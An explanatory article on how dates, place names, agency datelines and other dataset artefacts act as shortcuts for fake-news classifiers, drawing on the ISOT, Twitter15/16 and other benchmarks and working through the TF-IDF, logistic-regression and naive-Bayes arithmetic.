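# Dates, place names and other dataset tokens as shortcuts in fake-news detection

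## What a fake-news classifier is trained on

A fake-news classifier is a program that labels a news article real or fake based on its text. Researchers gather articles that are already labeled, and a machine-learning algorithm finds patterns of wording that separate the two groups. These patterns may have nothing to do with whether an article is true. For example, an invented news agency report might begin, "WASHINGTON (Reuters) - The Senate voted on Wednesday to extend the federal debt limit." A fact-checker would check whether the Senate voted, and on what. The day is a small part of the claim, and the word "Wednesday" appears in both true and false reports. The opening, which journalists call the dateline, gives the place, often the date, and the agency. It shows where the report comes from, and some readers will reasonably trust Reuters more than an unfamiliar website, but anyone can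 type a Reuters dateline.

The true and false articles in training datasets usually come from different publishers, and often from different periods and places. A word like "Wednesday" or "Washington" can then predict an article's label even though it has no bearing on whether the article is true.

### The task and its labels

The survey *Fake news detection* describes most detection techniques as supervised binary classification. "Supervised" means that people supply the right answers in advance. The easiest way to do this is with publisher-level labels, which count every article from an outlet as real or fake according to the outlet's reputation. In *NELA-GT-2018*, Nørregaard, Horne and Adalı (2019) gathered 713,000 articles published by 194 outlets between February and November 2018. They attached ratings of the outlets from eight assessment sites, covering such things as reliability,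 bias and transparency, so nobody had to read the articles one by one.

Article-level labels take far more work. The documentation of *FakeNewsNet*, another data collection, describes the earlier BuzzFeedNews set, for which five journalists checked 1,627 articles claim by claim. The set covers what nine news agencies published on Facebook during about a week before the 2016 US election. LIAR labels individual statements. It contains some 12,800 short political statements from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, each graded on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants-fire".

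Labelling by publisher takes less work than labelling each article, but it marks a disreputable outlet's accurate stories as fake. *Detecting Opinion Spam and Fake News Using N-gram Analysis and Semantic Similarity* (Ahmed, 2017) even counts poorly written, partly true articles as a kind of fake news. Strictly speaking, an algorithm trained on publisher-level labels learns to tell one set of outlets from another. How well it can also tell true stories from false ones depends on what else differs between the outlets.

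### From articles to numbers

Researchers test whether a classifier has learned anything general by holding back some labelled articles. The algorithm sets its parameters on the training set, and the researchers then count its errors on the held-back test set. Many also keep a small validation set for choosing between versions of the program. Ahmed ran five rounds, each with about 80% of the articles for training and 20% for testing. Verma, an independent researcher, used 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing in the preprint *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026).

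When the training and test sets come from the same collection, they share its peculiarities, so the test cannot show whether the classifier relies on them. Some researchers therefore use a source-disjoint split, in which no publisher appears in both sets, or a topic-disjoint split, in which no subject category appears in both.

Before training, software splits each text into tokens, the words or word pieces that the classifier takes as input. Ahmed also put everything in lower case, stripped the punctuation, reduced words to their stems and deleted stop words, common words such as "on" and "the" that supposedly add only noise. Without the stemming, this turns the example sentence into "washington", "reuters", "senate", "voted", "wednesday", "extend", "federal", "debt" and "limit". The city, the agency and the weekday make up a third of what remains. A classifier that works on single words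 loses their order. To recover some of it, researchers add n-grams, runs of n neighbouring words, so that "debt limit" becomes a feature of its own. Larger language models such as DistilBERT, which has about 66 million parameters, work on word pieces and can represent each in its context.

Simpler classifiers need a number for every token, and a common choice is TF-IDF (term frequency-inverse document frequency). It scores a word higher the more often it occurs in a document and the fewer documents contain it. In Ahmed's example, a word occurs five times in a 200-word document, so its term frequency is 0.025. If 100 of 500 documents contain the word, its inverse document frequency is 1 + log(500/100), or about 1.70 with logarithms to base 10, and the product is about 0.042. A word that occurred just as often but appeared in all 500 documents would score only 0.025. Verma uses a variant that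 replaces the raw count with one plus its natural logarithm, so ten occurrences count 3.3 times as much as one, instead of ten times. This raises the scores of words like "wednesday", which a report may use only once, relative to words it repeats. TF-IDF doesn't use the labels, which come in during training, when the algorithm gives each token a weight.

### How researchers score a classifier

Accuracy is the share of test articles that the classifier labels correctly. Precision (P) is the share of flagged articles that carry the fake label, and recall (R) is the share of fake articles that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. On 7,766 test articles, Verma's selected linear classifier correctly flagged 3,536 fake ones, missed 44 and wrongly flagged 24 real ones. That gives a precision of 0.993, a recall of 0.988 and an F1 of 0.9905.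 Near-perfect scores like this are usual for this corpus.

F1 depends on the cut-off for flagging an article and on how common fake articles are. In that test, 46% of the articles were fake. If only 1% were fake and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, then among 10,000 articles it would correctly flag about 99 fake ones and wrongly flag about 57 real ones, and F1 would drop to roughly 0.77.

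Average precision needs no cut-off. To compute it, one sorts the articles from most to least suspicious, calculates the share of fake articles in the list down to each fake article, and averages those shares. The ranking fake, real, fake gives shares of 1 and 2/3, so its average precision is 0.83. A random ranking scores about the same as the overall share of fake articles, so the baseline changes with that share. Verma therefore goes too far in treating this measure, too, as unaffected by it.

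### The ISOT corpus

Much of the direct evidence on weekday and city names comes from one collection, the ISOT corpus, which grew out of Hadeer Ahmed's master's thesis at the University of Victoria. Ahmed collected the articles labelled real from Reuters.com and took those labelled fake from an existing dataset on Kaggle, a data-sharing site. The fake articles came from websites that PolitiFact considered unreliable. The thesis describes 12,600 articles of each class, all political, published in 2016 and longer than 200 characters.

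The corpus began with an attempt to keep differences of period out of the data. Ahmed first tried a mixture of articles from different years and on various political topics, and the classifier reached 98% accuracy. She then gathered new data so that real and fake articles would come from the same year and even the same month, and narrowed the subject to the 2016 US election. On 2,000 of these articles, half real and half fake, the best classifier reached 92%. *Detection of Online Fake News Using N-Gram Analysis and Machine Learning Techniques* (Ahmed, Traore and Saad, 2017) gives the same figure. Because the topic changed along with the dates, the six-point drop does not measure the effect of dates alone.

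The version that researchers now download is larger, and the month-by-month matching no longer holds. *Detecting opinion spams and fake news using text classification*, a journal article by the same group, was published on 29 December 2017 and mentions a newly introduced fake-news dataset. The latest articles in today's corpus date from 19 February 2018, so at least some must have been added after the paper was published. Verma counted 44,898 articles in the public distribution, mostly on US politics in 2016 and 2017. The composition, by Verma's count, is as follows.

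| | Real | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 21,417 | 23,481 |
| Origin | Reuters | Websites flagged as unreliable |
| Subject categories | politicsNews 11,272; worldnews 10,145 | News 9,050; politics 6,841; left-news 4,459; Government News 1,570; US_News 783; Middle-east 778 |
| Mean length after cleaning, in tokens | 395.8 | 436.7 |
| Duplicate article bodies | 225 | 6,026 |

Accounts of where the articles came from differ slightly. The University of Victoria says the truthful ones came from "different legitimate news sites", while *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* (2023) gives Reuters.com as their only source and says that both Wikipedia and PolitiFact flagged the fake outlets. Reuters was almost certainly the only source of the truthful articles, since Ahmed's own account agrees and Verma found the agency's tag in nearly all of them. A typical one, in a copy of the data that someone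 uploaded to Hugging Face as *fake news dataset*, begins "WASHINGTON (Reuters) -" and reports what a Republican politician called himself "on Sunday".

The labels in ISOT are therefore publisher-level labels. They are an extreme case because the articles labelled true all come from a single news agency, while those labelled false come from a group of disreputable websites.

### Shortcuts, spurious correlations and memorisation

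A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the dataset but not in the task itself. Verma formalizes this by splitting a document into its content c, which bears on whether the article is true, and its provenance signature s, the traces of style, formatting and editing that a publisher leaves in its texts. Weekday names and datelines belong to s. The mutual information I(s; y) measures how much knowing s reduces uncertainty about the label y. In a corpus whose classes come from separate publishers, I(s; y) is much higher than in the stream of news the detector is meant to classify.

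A shortcut is a decision rule that exploits a spurious correlation. It works on the benchmark because of how the data were collected, and it fails on data collected differently. The current use of the term goes back to an article by Geirhos and colleagues, "Shortcut learning in deep neural networks" (2020), which Verma follows. Counting words in a corpus is enough to establish a spurious correlation, but showing that a trained model uses it as a shortcut requires experiments on the model. Even if weekdays correlate with the labels in a corpus, a given classifier may rely mainly on something else. The usual experiment is a counterfactual test, in which the researcher changes one feature of a text, such as the weekday, leaves the rest alone and checks whether the classifier's verdict changes.

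Reuters is more reliable than the flagged websites, so a classifier that recognises Reuters prose is using some evidence of reliability. The outlet ratings in Nørregaard and colleagues' collection rest on the same idea. But anyone who wants that evidence can look up the publisher without a classifier. Judging a story by whether it reads like Reuters also fails for a careful newspaper with a different house style, for an error in a Reuters report, and for a fabricated story with a dateline added.

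Critics of these detectors often say that they have memorised their data. Strictly, memorisation means recalling particular training texts, or the label that belongs to a particular source. Verma found that in an ordinary random split of ISOT, 1,739 of 8,978 test articles (19.37%) also appeared word for word in the training set, so a classifier could label them by recall. Yet when he removed the duplicates, a simple classifier's F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9865. Recall of whole articles therefore seems to account for little of the score, although his method catches only exact copies, so lightly edited ones remain.

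In the loose sense, memorisation means learning a link between a word and a label that holds only in the dataset. A classifier that treats "wednesday" as a sign of a real article will apply that rule to articles it was not trained on, so removing duplicates does not solve the problem. The counterfactual test is the right check for this kind of memorisation. The natural check for recall of a source's label is a source-disjoint split, but ISOT cannot be split this way because all its real articles come from one publisher, which would have to appear in both the training and test sets.

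Whether trained detectors learn to rely on weekdays, months, cities and similar tokens remains to be established. If they do, a writer who knew this might be able to get a false article past a detector or have a true one flagged, and developers would need ways to find and remove the dependence. The evidence on weekday and city names depends heavily on ISOT and on Verma's single-author preprint. There is broader evidence on whether detectors learn anything that carries over from one collection to another. *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?*, for instance, compares twelve models on five datasets.

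## How dates and place names come to predict the label

A word like "Wednesday" can come to predict the label in four ways. The publishers in one class may write dates and places differently from those in the other. The two classes may come from different periods, or may cover different subjects and countries. Collectors who search for posts about particular events may also give every post about an event the same label. ISOT's two classes differ in style, period and subject. Searching by event is more common in collections of tweets.

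### House style

A news agency sells its reports to newspapers and websites in many countries, which may publish them hours or days later. "Yesterday" could be wrong by the time anyone reads it, and "here" means little to a reader elsewhere, so agency reporters name the weekday and the city. A partisan website that publishes its own posts immediately can write "today" or give no day. If all the articles labelled true in a dataset come from an agency and all those labelled false come from such websites, weekdays and datelines will be more common in the true articles, regardless of whether each story is accurate.

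Verma found the tag "(Reuters)" in 99.21% of ISOT's real articles and 0.04% of its fake ones, so about 170 real articles lack the tag and about nine fake ones have it. A program that checked only for the tag would label about 99.6% of the corpus correctly. Verma's selected classifier, which he trained and tested on articles without the tag, was 99.1% accurate.

The tag is easy to delete, and Verma also deleted the dateline around it. This removes the city at the start of the report but leaves the weekday, which is in the next sentence. Cutting "WASHINGTON (Reuters) -" from the invented Senate report leaves "The Senate voted on Wednesday" intact. City names also remain wherever the story repeats them. If researchers leave the tag in, the classifier gets the city and the agency together. The blog post *A Classifier That Reads No Articles Still Hits F1 = 1.000* describes a separate run on the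 same corpus in which "washington reuters" was among the terms that counted most heavily towards the real class.

The flagged websites also have a house style, which includes captions such as "featured image" and credits to the photo agency Getty Images. These words predict the fake label for the same reason that weekdays predict the real one.

### Collection periods

Collectors often take true and false articles from separate archives, which may not cover the same months. Ahmed matched the months in her early data, but they no longer match in the current version of ISOT. Verma counted 2,926 fake articles, about 12% of the fake articles in the dataset, with dates outside the range of the real ones. Within the period that both classes cover, Verma found that only 11.3% of the latest fifth of articles were fake, compared with 46.1% of the whole cleaned corpus. A person or scandal that first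 made news in those last months would therefore appear mostly in articles labelled real.

The exact counts depend on how a program reads ISOT's date field. *A Classifier That Reads No Articles Still Hits F1 = 1.000* reports that only 33,285 of the 44,898 entries converted to a date. Verma's range of dates is wider than the blog post's, so he probably converted more entries.

Most detectors use only the text of an article, so its date can affect their predictions only if the wording reveals it. Some articles state the year or month, and others mention people and events that were in the news only briefly.

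Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021), in *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, showed how much the period alone can reveal. They worked with Twitter15 and Twitter16, two collections of tweets that sort posts into true, false and unverified rumours and non-rumours. Every tweet has an ID number, and its first digits depend on when the user posted it. Pelrine and his co-authors trained a random forest on the first two or three digits and gave it no text at all. (A random forest is a set of decision trees. Each tree sorts the inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the trees then vote.)

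On Twitter15 the digits predicted the labels moderately well and made the non-rumours trivial to identify. On Twitter16 the forest performed almost as well as the best detectors of the time. Pelrine and colleagues point out that words about the 2016 election campaigns reveal when someone posted a tweet, much as its ID does. A text classifier can therefore use the period to predict the label even when its input contains no dates.

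### Subject matter and geography

Each of ISOT's subject categories appears in only one class. Verma trained a classifier on the subject field alone, and it reached an F1 of 1.000 with a vocabulary of nine tokens. The blog post reports the same score for the subject and date fields together, on 1,993 held-out articles. When a classifier's inputs include the subject field, its score therefore doesn't show how well it classifies articles from their text.

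The two classes can share topics despite this perfect score, because the file of real articles and the file of fake ones seem to use different category names, as *A Classifier That Reads No Articles Still Hits F1 = 1.000* suggests. For example, "politicsNews" in the real file and "politics" in the fake one presumably cover many of the same topics. A classifier that reads only the articles doesn't have access to those names and has to rely on the topics themselves.

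The topics of the real and fake articles seem to differ, especially in geography. World news makes up 47% of the real articles, while the only fake category named after a foreign region, Middle-east, makes up 3% of the fake ones. Some fake articles in the broad category "News" may also cover foreign countries, which would narrow the gap. Still, the names of foreign capitals are probably more common in the real articles. A false story set in Ankara or Seoul would then look more like a real article because of its location.

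An experiment in *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection* (Torabi Asr and Taboada, 2018) bears on the role of topic. Torabi Asr and Taboada trained a linear classifier on part of a dataset of roughly 20,000 articles from eight sources. Each source had a single label: trusted, satire, hoax or propaganda. The trusted articles came from Gigaword, an archive of newswire text, so datelines may have been a clue here too. They then tested the classifier on three collections in which people had judged each article individually.

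In one of these, the collectors had matched the topics of satirical and serious articles, and the classifier gave both groups much the same mix of labels. On 1,380 articles about the 2016 US election, it barely separated mostly false articles from mostly true ones. It did better on 145 articles about varied subjects that Torabi Asr and Taboada gathered from the fact-checking site Snopes. The classifier thus did worst where topic did not distinguish the groups. The collections also differ in other ways, and the election set contains only 64 mostly false articles, so the comparison suggests that topic matters but does not isolate its effect.

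### Collection around chosen events

Checking tweets one at a time is slow, so many collectors work by event. Wu and Hooi (2022) describe the usual procedure in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*. Collectors choose a story, often one that a fact-checking site has already rated. They extract keywords from the claim, search for posts containing them and keep the influential ones. In Twitter15 and Twitter16, every post then gets its event's rating.

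The keywords are mostly neutral names of places, people or objects, but the procedure ties each of them to a label. The largest event in Twitter15, the death of the actor Paul Walker, has 80 posts, all labelled true, and 78 of them contain his name. If these posts are split between the training and test sets, a classifier can label the test posts correctly by treating "paul walker" as a sign of truth, but it would then also be more likely to label a hoax about him as true.

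Events with more than five posts sharing a keyword account for over 70% of the posts in Twitter15 and Twitter16, and some of the posts are identical. Wu and Hooi found that detectors lose much of their accuracy when tested on events absent from the training data.

Place names can become event words in the same way. PHEME, another collection of tweets, covers breaking news such as the unrest in Ferguson, the shooting in Ottawa and the siege in Sydney. Its annotators judged the posts individually, so posts that name the same place can have different labels. But a classifier has few events to learn from. The five largest account for 96% of the 973 posts that Wu and Hooi sampled from PHEME.

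Labelling by event also produces plain errors. Snopes rated a claim about Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 false because the image was fabricated. The keyword search for Twitter15 also found a tweet that linked to an authentic Reuters photograph, and this tweet was labelled "false" as well. Such errors strengthen the link between the keywords and the label and make that link more misleading.

Wu and Hooi describe another problem, similar to the one in ISOT. Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine posts from several earlier collections to balance the classes, and some of those collections supplied only one label. In Twitter16, all the tweets from one of these collections are true. They also spread quickly and drew relatively few replies, so a detector based on how posts spread could identify the collection without using the text.

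### Words that recur and words that expire

A shortcut works for longer when its token keeps appearing in the news, as "Tuesday" and "March" do. An agency that names the weekday of each event this year will probably do so next year, so weekdays will still mark its reports long after the dataset was collected. "2016" and "Paul Walker" belong to a particular time, and a rule based on them applies to fewer articles as later news mentions them less.

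Researchers can look for the difference by training a classifier on earlier texts and testing it on later ones. On four rumour collections, *It's about Time* (2023) found that random splits significantly overestimate performance compared with these chronological splits. On ISOT, Verma found almost no loss, which he attributes to the stability of house style in 2016 and 2017. Other causes may contribute to the contrast, since the rumour collections consist of short posts and ISOT of full articles. But one would expect this contrast if the rumour detectors depend on event words and the ISOT classifiers on words that recur. Because weekdays recur, a classifier that relies on them can pass a chronological test.

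A word can keep appearing in the news after it has stopped predicting the label. Suppose that most of the fake articles in a dataset date from March and most of the real ones from other months. A classifier trained on the data would associate "March" with fake news and apply that link every spring, even though it held only for the collection period. The link between weekdays and Reuters is more durable because it comes from a habit of the publisher. Among city names, "Washington" appears in the news every week, while "Ferguson" was prominent for a limited time.

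### Tests on many datasets

Thibault, Tian and colleagues (2025) looked for such links across the field in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, published in the proceedings of the KDD conference on data mining. They describe 75 datasets and examine 45 of them closely. Thirty-six of the 45 consist of claims of one or two sentences, and nine consist of longer texts. The study builds on co-author Pelrine's tweet-ID test.

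The keyword test used a random forest trained only on the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, excluding stop words, with trees up to 20 splits deep. The measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the true and false classes. Random guessing in proportion to the class sizes scores about 50%. Forty common words give very little evidence about whether a particular claim is true, so a high score suggests that they stand in for a source, a topic or an event.

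For the time test, the forest's only input was the date, expressed as the number of days since the first date in the dataset. For collections of tweets without dates, the input was the first three digits of the tweet ID. Thibault and her co-authors could run the keyword test on 34 datasets, of which 12 failed. They could run the time test on only 19, because most datasets record neither dates nor IDs, and seven of the 19 failed. The table gives the macro F1, in per cent, for every dataset they flagged on either test.

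| Dataset | Type of text | 40 commonest words | Date or tweet ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BanFakeNews | Articles | 91.8 | 98.3 |
| ISOT | Articles | 91.8 | 87.7 |
| TI-CNN | Articles | 89.1 | 78.1 |
| Twitter16 | Tweets | 66.4 | 95.9 |
| Twitter15 | Tweets | 62.2 | 85.6 |
| IFND | Claims | 82.2 | Not tested |
| MM-COVID | Claims | 77.1 | Not tested |
| BenjaminPoliticalNews | Articles | 72.2 | Not tested |
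| TruthSeeker2023 | Tweets | 66.8 | Not tested |
| Celebrity | Articles | 64.0 | Not tested |
| CT-FAN | Articles | 62.2 | Not tested |
| CoAID | Claims | 60.9 | 48.3 (passed) |
| Rumors | Claims | 45.6 (passed) | 74.2 |
| MediaEval | Tweets | Not tested | 72.2 |

ISOT, TI-CNN, BanFakeNews and the two Twitter collections failed both tests. BanFakeNews, which contains about 50,000 articles in Bangla, is the most extreme case. Only about 4% of its articles are false, yet the forest reached a macro F1 of 98.3% from the date alone, which is possible only if it found nearly all of the false articles.

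The study sets no fixed threshold for failing a test. Its text describes the remaining datasets as much better balanced over time, but its summary table marks some of them as failures, such as ClaimsKG and FibVID, which scored about 62% on the time test. The news-article datasets that failed both tests scored so high that the choice of threshold does not affect their result.

On ISOT, the forty words gave 91.8%, well below the 99.6% that the Reuters tag would give by itself. The agency's name was therefore probably not among them, and other common words were enough to reach that score. Thibault and colleagues do not list the forty words, so it is unclear whether they include any weekdays. Most of the date score of 87.7% must come from the uneven mix of real and fake articles within the period the two classes share. A rule that labelled the 2,926 fake articles dated outside the real articles'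 range as fake, and guessed at random on the rest, would score only about 53%.

The study does give word counts for some of the other datasets, including counts for place names. In MM-COVID, a collection of claims about the pandemic, "India" occurs in 142 true items and one false one. TruthSeeker2023 consists of tweets that its makers found by searching for keywords from PolitiFact claims. Tweets in it that mention "michigan" are consistently labelled "false", as are 10,620 of the 10,664 that mention "Biden". In IFND, a collection of Indian news, the word "fact" occurs in 9,367 false items and 17 true ones, presumably because many of the false items come from fact-checking columns.

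A failed test, like a word count, shows that a dataset contains a spurious correlation, but not that any particular detector uses it as a shortcut. A pass is even weaker evidence, because a dataset can pass with forty common words and still have strong links between rarer words and the label. LIAR, for example, scored 39.5% on the keyword test and has no entry for time.

### The condition in symbols

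In symbols, Verma's comparison between the benchmark and ordinary use is:

I(s; y) in the benchmark ≫ I(s; y) in use

As before, s is an article's provenance signature and y is its label. Their mutual information is I(s; y) = H(y) − H(y | s), where H(y), the entropy of the label, is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the article, and H(y | s) is the uncertainty that remains once s is known. I(s; y) ranges from zero, when provenance has no bearing on the label, to H(y), when provenance completely determines it.

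ISOT is close to that maximum, since 52.3% of its articles are fake and H(y) is 0.998 bits. Knowing an article's subject field removes all uncertainty about its label. Knowing whether the Reuters tag is present leaves only about 0.035 bits, so the tag provides about 0.96 bits of information about the label.

In ordinary use, an article's source may predict its label much less well than in ISOT. Suppose that half the articles reaching a detector come from an agency and half from other outlets, and that 1% of the agency's articles and 10% of the others are false. H(y) is then about 0.31 bits, and knowing whether an article came from the agency removes about 0.03 bits, a tenth of the uncertainty. In ISOT, the tag removes more than 96%. A detector that judged articles by their source would look nearly perfect on ISOT but be of little use in this example. Adding more articles from the same publishers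 to ISOT would not help, because they would have the same link between s and y.

Verma's definition of s fits house style well, but "paul walker" in Twitter15 identifies an event, and the digits of a tweet ID indicate when the tweet was posted. To cover those cases too, s has to include the period, the subject and the event for which the collectors selected a text. The inequality also treats s as a whole. A single weekday name appears in only some of the agency's reports, so it carries much less information about the label than the tag does.

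## How a classifier learns these words

A spurious correlation in a dataset affects a classifier only if training makes it part of the decision rule. This is easy to follow in a linear classifier, which keeps one weight for each token and adds up the weighted values. The Stanford lecture slides *Logistic Regression* divide such a classifier into four parts: numbers that represent the input, a function that converts them into a probability, a loss that measures the errors, and an algorithm that reduces the loss.

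### One word's path to the verdict

Take a full-length article that contains the invented sentence "The Senate voted on Wednesday to extend the federal debt limit" and mentions no other weekday. Verma's version of TF-IDF turns the word "wednesday" into a number as follows:

tf′ = 1 + ln(count)

idf = ln((1 + N) / (1 + df)) + 1

x = tf′ × idf / L

N is the number of training articles, and df is the number that contain the word. L is the length of the article's vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared tf′ × idf values of all its tokens. Dividing by L keeps long articles from getting larger values just because they contain more words.

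Verma trained on 27,177 articles. Suppose 5,000 of them contain "wednesday" (an invented figure). The idf is then ln(27,178/5,001) + 1, or 2.69, and since the word occurs once, tf′ is 1. The average training article has about 190 different features, counting single words and pairs. If their typical size before the division is 5, L is about 5 × √190, or 69, and x is about 0.039.

Logistic regression multiplies each token's value by its weight w, adds the products and a constant b, and converts the sum z into a probability:

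z = b + Σ w x

P(fake) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A negative weight counts towards real and a positive one towards fake. If "wednesday" has a weight of −6, it contributes −0.23 to the sum. This would lower the probability of fake from 50% to 44% if everything else in the article cancelled out, but only from 95% to about 94% if the other words pointed strongly to fake. In a full-length article, a single weekday can therefore change the classification only when the rest of the text puts the probability close to 50%.

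The same word counts for more in a short text. After stop-word removal, the Senate sentence on its own has seven words and six pairs of neighbouring words, so L is much smaller.

| | Full-length article | The sentence alone |
|---|---|---|
| tf′ × idf for "wednesday" | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| Vector length L | 69 | 18 |
| TF-IDF value x | 0.039 | 0.149 |
| Contribution at a weight of −6 | −0.23 | −0.90 |
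| P(fake) if the rest cancels out | 44% | 29% |

The weekday can also affect the score as part of a word pair. "Voted wednesday" gets its own weight if it occurs in at least five training articles and is common enough to enter Verma's 50,000-feature vocabulary.

### Why the weight points towards real

The weight comes from training. For a single article, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)) if the label is fake and ln(1 + e^z) if it is real. It is close to zero when the classifier is confidently right and grows steadily when it is confidently wrong. Its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases, is:

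gradient = (p − y) × x

Here p is the probability the classifier currently gives that an article is fake, and y is 1 if the article is labelled fake and 0 if it is labelled real. The gradient depends on the current error and the word's value in the article, not on the word's meaning.

Suppose all weights start at zero, so that p is 0.5 for every article. Each real article that contains "wednesday" adds 0.5x to the total gradient for that word's weight, and each fake one subtracts 0.5x. If the word occurs in 60 of 100 real articles and 20 of 100 fake ones, and x is 0.039 each time, the total is 0.5 × 0.039 × (60 − 20) = 0.78. A positive gradient means that raising the weight would increase the loss, so the algorithm lowers the weight below zero, and the word then shifts predictions towards real. Any other word with the same counts and the same x would get the same gradient.

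Classifiers learn shortcuts like these in other tasks too. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a logistic regression on sentences from film reviews. The model gave "spielberg" a positive weight because many reviews of Steven Spielberg's films are favourable. It gave "seagal", the surname of an actor known for martial-arts films, a more negative weight than "failure".

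A classifier can learn opposite associations for the same date from different datasets. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) lists the five highest-weight words for each class in two datasets. "2018" was among the words for reliable news in FakeNewsNet and for unreliable news in r/Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts.

As training continues, the errors shrink, and each word's weight comes to depend on the other words. Verma's logistic regression minimises the total loss plus a penalty of half the sum of the squared weights. At the minimum, each word's weight equals the sum of (y − p) × x over the training articles. A word therefore gets little weight if other words already classify its articles well. If the Reuters tag stays in the text, "wednesday" has few errors left to correct. Once researchers delete the tag, weekdays should gain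 weight, even though their frequencies have not changed.

The penalty also spreads weight over words that occur together. Suppose that "washington" and "wednesday" always appeared in the same articles with the same values. A weight of −6 on one alone would add 18 to the penalty. Weights of −3 on both would give every article the same score and add only 9. Real words overlap less exactly, but the tendency is the same, so a classifier can depend heavily on datelines and weekdays as a group without giving any one of them a very large weight.

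### Adding up several words

Naive Bayes, an older and simpler method, gets its weights by counting. Take an invented dataset in which "wednesday" occurs in 60% of real articles and 20% of fake ones. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. If a new article is equally likely to be real or fake before anyone reads it, finding the word moves the odds from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, a 75% probability of real. Five different words with the same frequencies would multiply the odds by 3 five times, giving 243 to 1, or 99.6%. (Verma's naive Bayes model works with the words' TF-IDF values instead of the share of articles that contain them, but it combines the evidence in the same way.)

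The multiplication is valid only if the words are independent within each class, meaning that the presence of one word does not change the probability of the others among real articles or among fake ones. Date and place words are not independent because they come from the same writing habit. An article that opens with a city is also likely to name the day.

Suppose that an article in agency style has a 90% chance of containing each of the five words, and an article in any other style has a 10% chance. If 62.5% of real articles and 12.5% of fake ones are in agency style, each word again occurs in 60% of real and 20% of fake articles. The first word still gives odds of 3 to 1 that the article is real. A second raises them to about 4.6 to 1, but all five together raise them only to about 5 to 1, or 83%. An article with all five words is almost certainly in agency style, which is five times as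 common among real articles, so more words of the same kind would barely change the odds.

The overstatement can change a verdict when other evidence points the other way. Suppose the article also has two independent features that are each ten times as common in fake articles. Naive Bayes would weigh 243 against 100 and call the article real. The correct comparison is 5 against 100, so the article is about 95% likely to be fake.

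Rennie, Shih and colleagues say in *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers* that the method's assumptions make it fast but harm its results. The harm was modest on ISOT, where Verma's naive Bayes model reached an F1 of 0.956, against 0.991 for the best linear classifier. When nearly all the words in an article favor the same label, counting them too often makes the classifier overconfident but doesn't change its answer.

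Logistic regression fits all the weights together, so it can give each of five overlapping words a smaller weight. But it still adds the contributions, and it cannot lower the fifth word's weight when the other four are present.

### Short phrases in convolutional networks

A convolutional network first replaces every word with a vector, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for words that people use in similar ways. It then slides a set of filters along the text, and each filter scores every phrase of a few neighbouring words. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) gives this score as the product u · f, where u is the vector of the phrase and f is the filter. A step called max-pooling keeps only each filter's highest score in the text, and another step, called ReLU, then replaces that score with zero if it is negative.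 A final linear layer weighs the results from all the filters.

If a filter gives "voted on Wednesday" a high score, repeating the phrase has no further effect. If the vectors for the weekdays are similar, the same filter will probably respond to "voted on Thursday" as well. A convolutional network can therefore treat the weekdays as a single cue, while a linear classifier has to learn a separate weight for each day.

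It is harder to tell what a filter has learned, because max-pooling keeps each filter's highest score even when nothing in the text fits the filter well. Jacovi and his co-authors set the low scores to zero in a model trained on film reviews. This discarded about 44% of the scores, and the model became slightly more accurate. They also found that one filter often responds to several unrelated families of phrases.

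*Machine Learning for Detection of Fake News* (O'Brien, 2018), a master's thesis at MIT, applied this kind of analysis to news. O'Brien combined about 12,000 articles from 244 websites flagged as unreliable with just over 9,000 from *The Guardian* and just over 2,000 from *The New York Times*. All dated from 26 October to 25 November 2016, so the two classes covered the same month. The network had 128 filters, each three words wide. To explain a classification, O'Brien picked the filters that contributed most to it and traced each one back to the three words that produced its highest score.

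O'Brien knew that the network might learn features that identify an article's source. Some of the unreliable articles had their author, website, date and title at the top of the text, so she removed these and anything before them. She later deleted every word not in an English dictionary, which also removed numbers and web addresses and cut the vocabulary by 75%. She had hoped this would remove proper nouns too, but some remained.

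The network still learned a shortcut. *Guardian* articles ended with a row of sharing buttons, and the words "this content" remained at the end of the text after the dictionary step. Many of the filters responded to these words. The network confidently classified one *Guardian* article as real, and when O'Brien deleted the leftover words, it just as confidently classified the article as fake. After she removed the footer from the whole dataset, a newly trained network classified the same article correctly using other phrases. The model that O'Brien considered most representative was 95.8% accurate.

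O'Brien's lists of learned words include some for time and place. One filter responded to "england", "wales", "north", "east" and "oxford". The British place names may well reflect the large share of *Guardian* articles in the data. Another filter responded to "thanksgiving" and "autumn". In an article about aliens that the network correctly labelled fake, the phrase "past week" counted towards real, but the phrases about aliens outweighed it.

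One filter's list includes "august", but none of the published lists contains a weekday. The dictionary step probably did not remove every weekday name, since "england" and "thanksgiving" survived it. Still, the lists don't show that the network ignored weekdays, because the main list leaves out words that were common in the important phrases of both classes, and the lists for individual filters are only examples. The thesis supports the broader point that a network will use a fragment of publisher formatting that predicts the label, even if the fragment is nearly meaningless.

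O'Brien interpreted other words on the lists as signs of how real and fake news are written. Cautious words like "largely" and "possibly" counted towards real, and emphatic ones like "totally" towards fake. In MIT News' *Peering under the hood of fake-news detectors*, however, the computer scientist Preslav Nakov asked how researchers could prevent a system trained on these data from learning that real news must sound like those two newspapers. Caution may be typical of careful reporting, but with only two newspapers in the real class, it could also be part of their house style.

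### Fine-tuned transformers

A transformer starts out as a language model already trained on a large amount of general text. Each layer updates the vector of every word piece with information from the other word pieces. RoBERTa, the transformer Zhou and his co-authors used, places a special marker at the start of the text, and a final layer predicts the label from the marker's vector. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole model using labelled articles.

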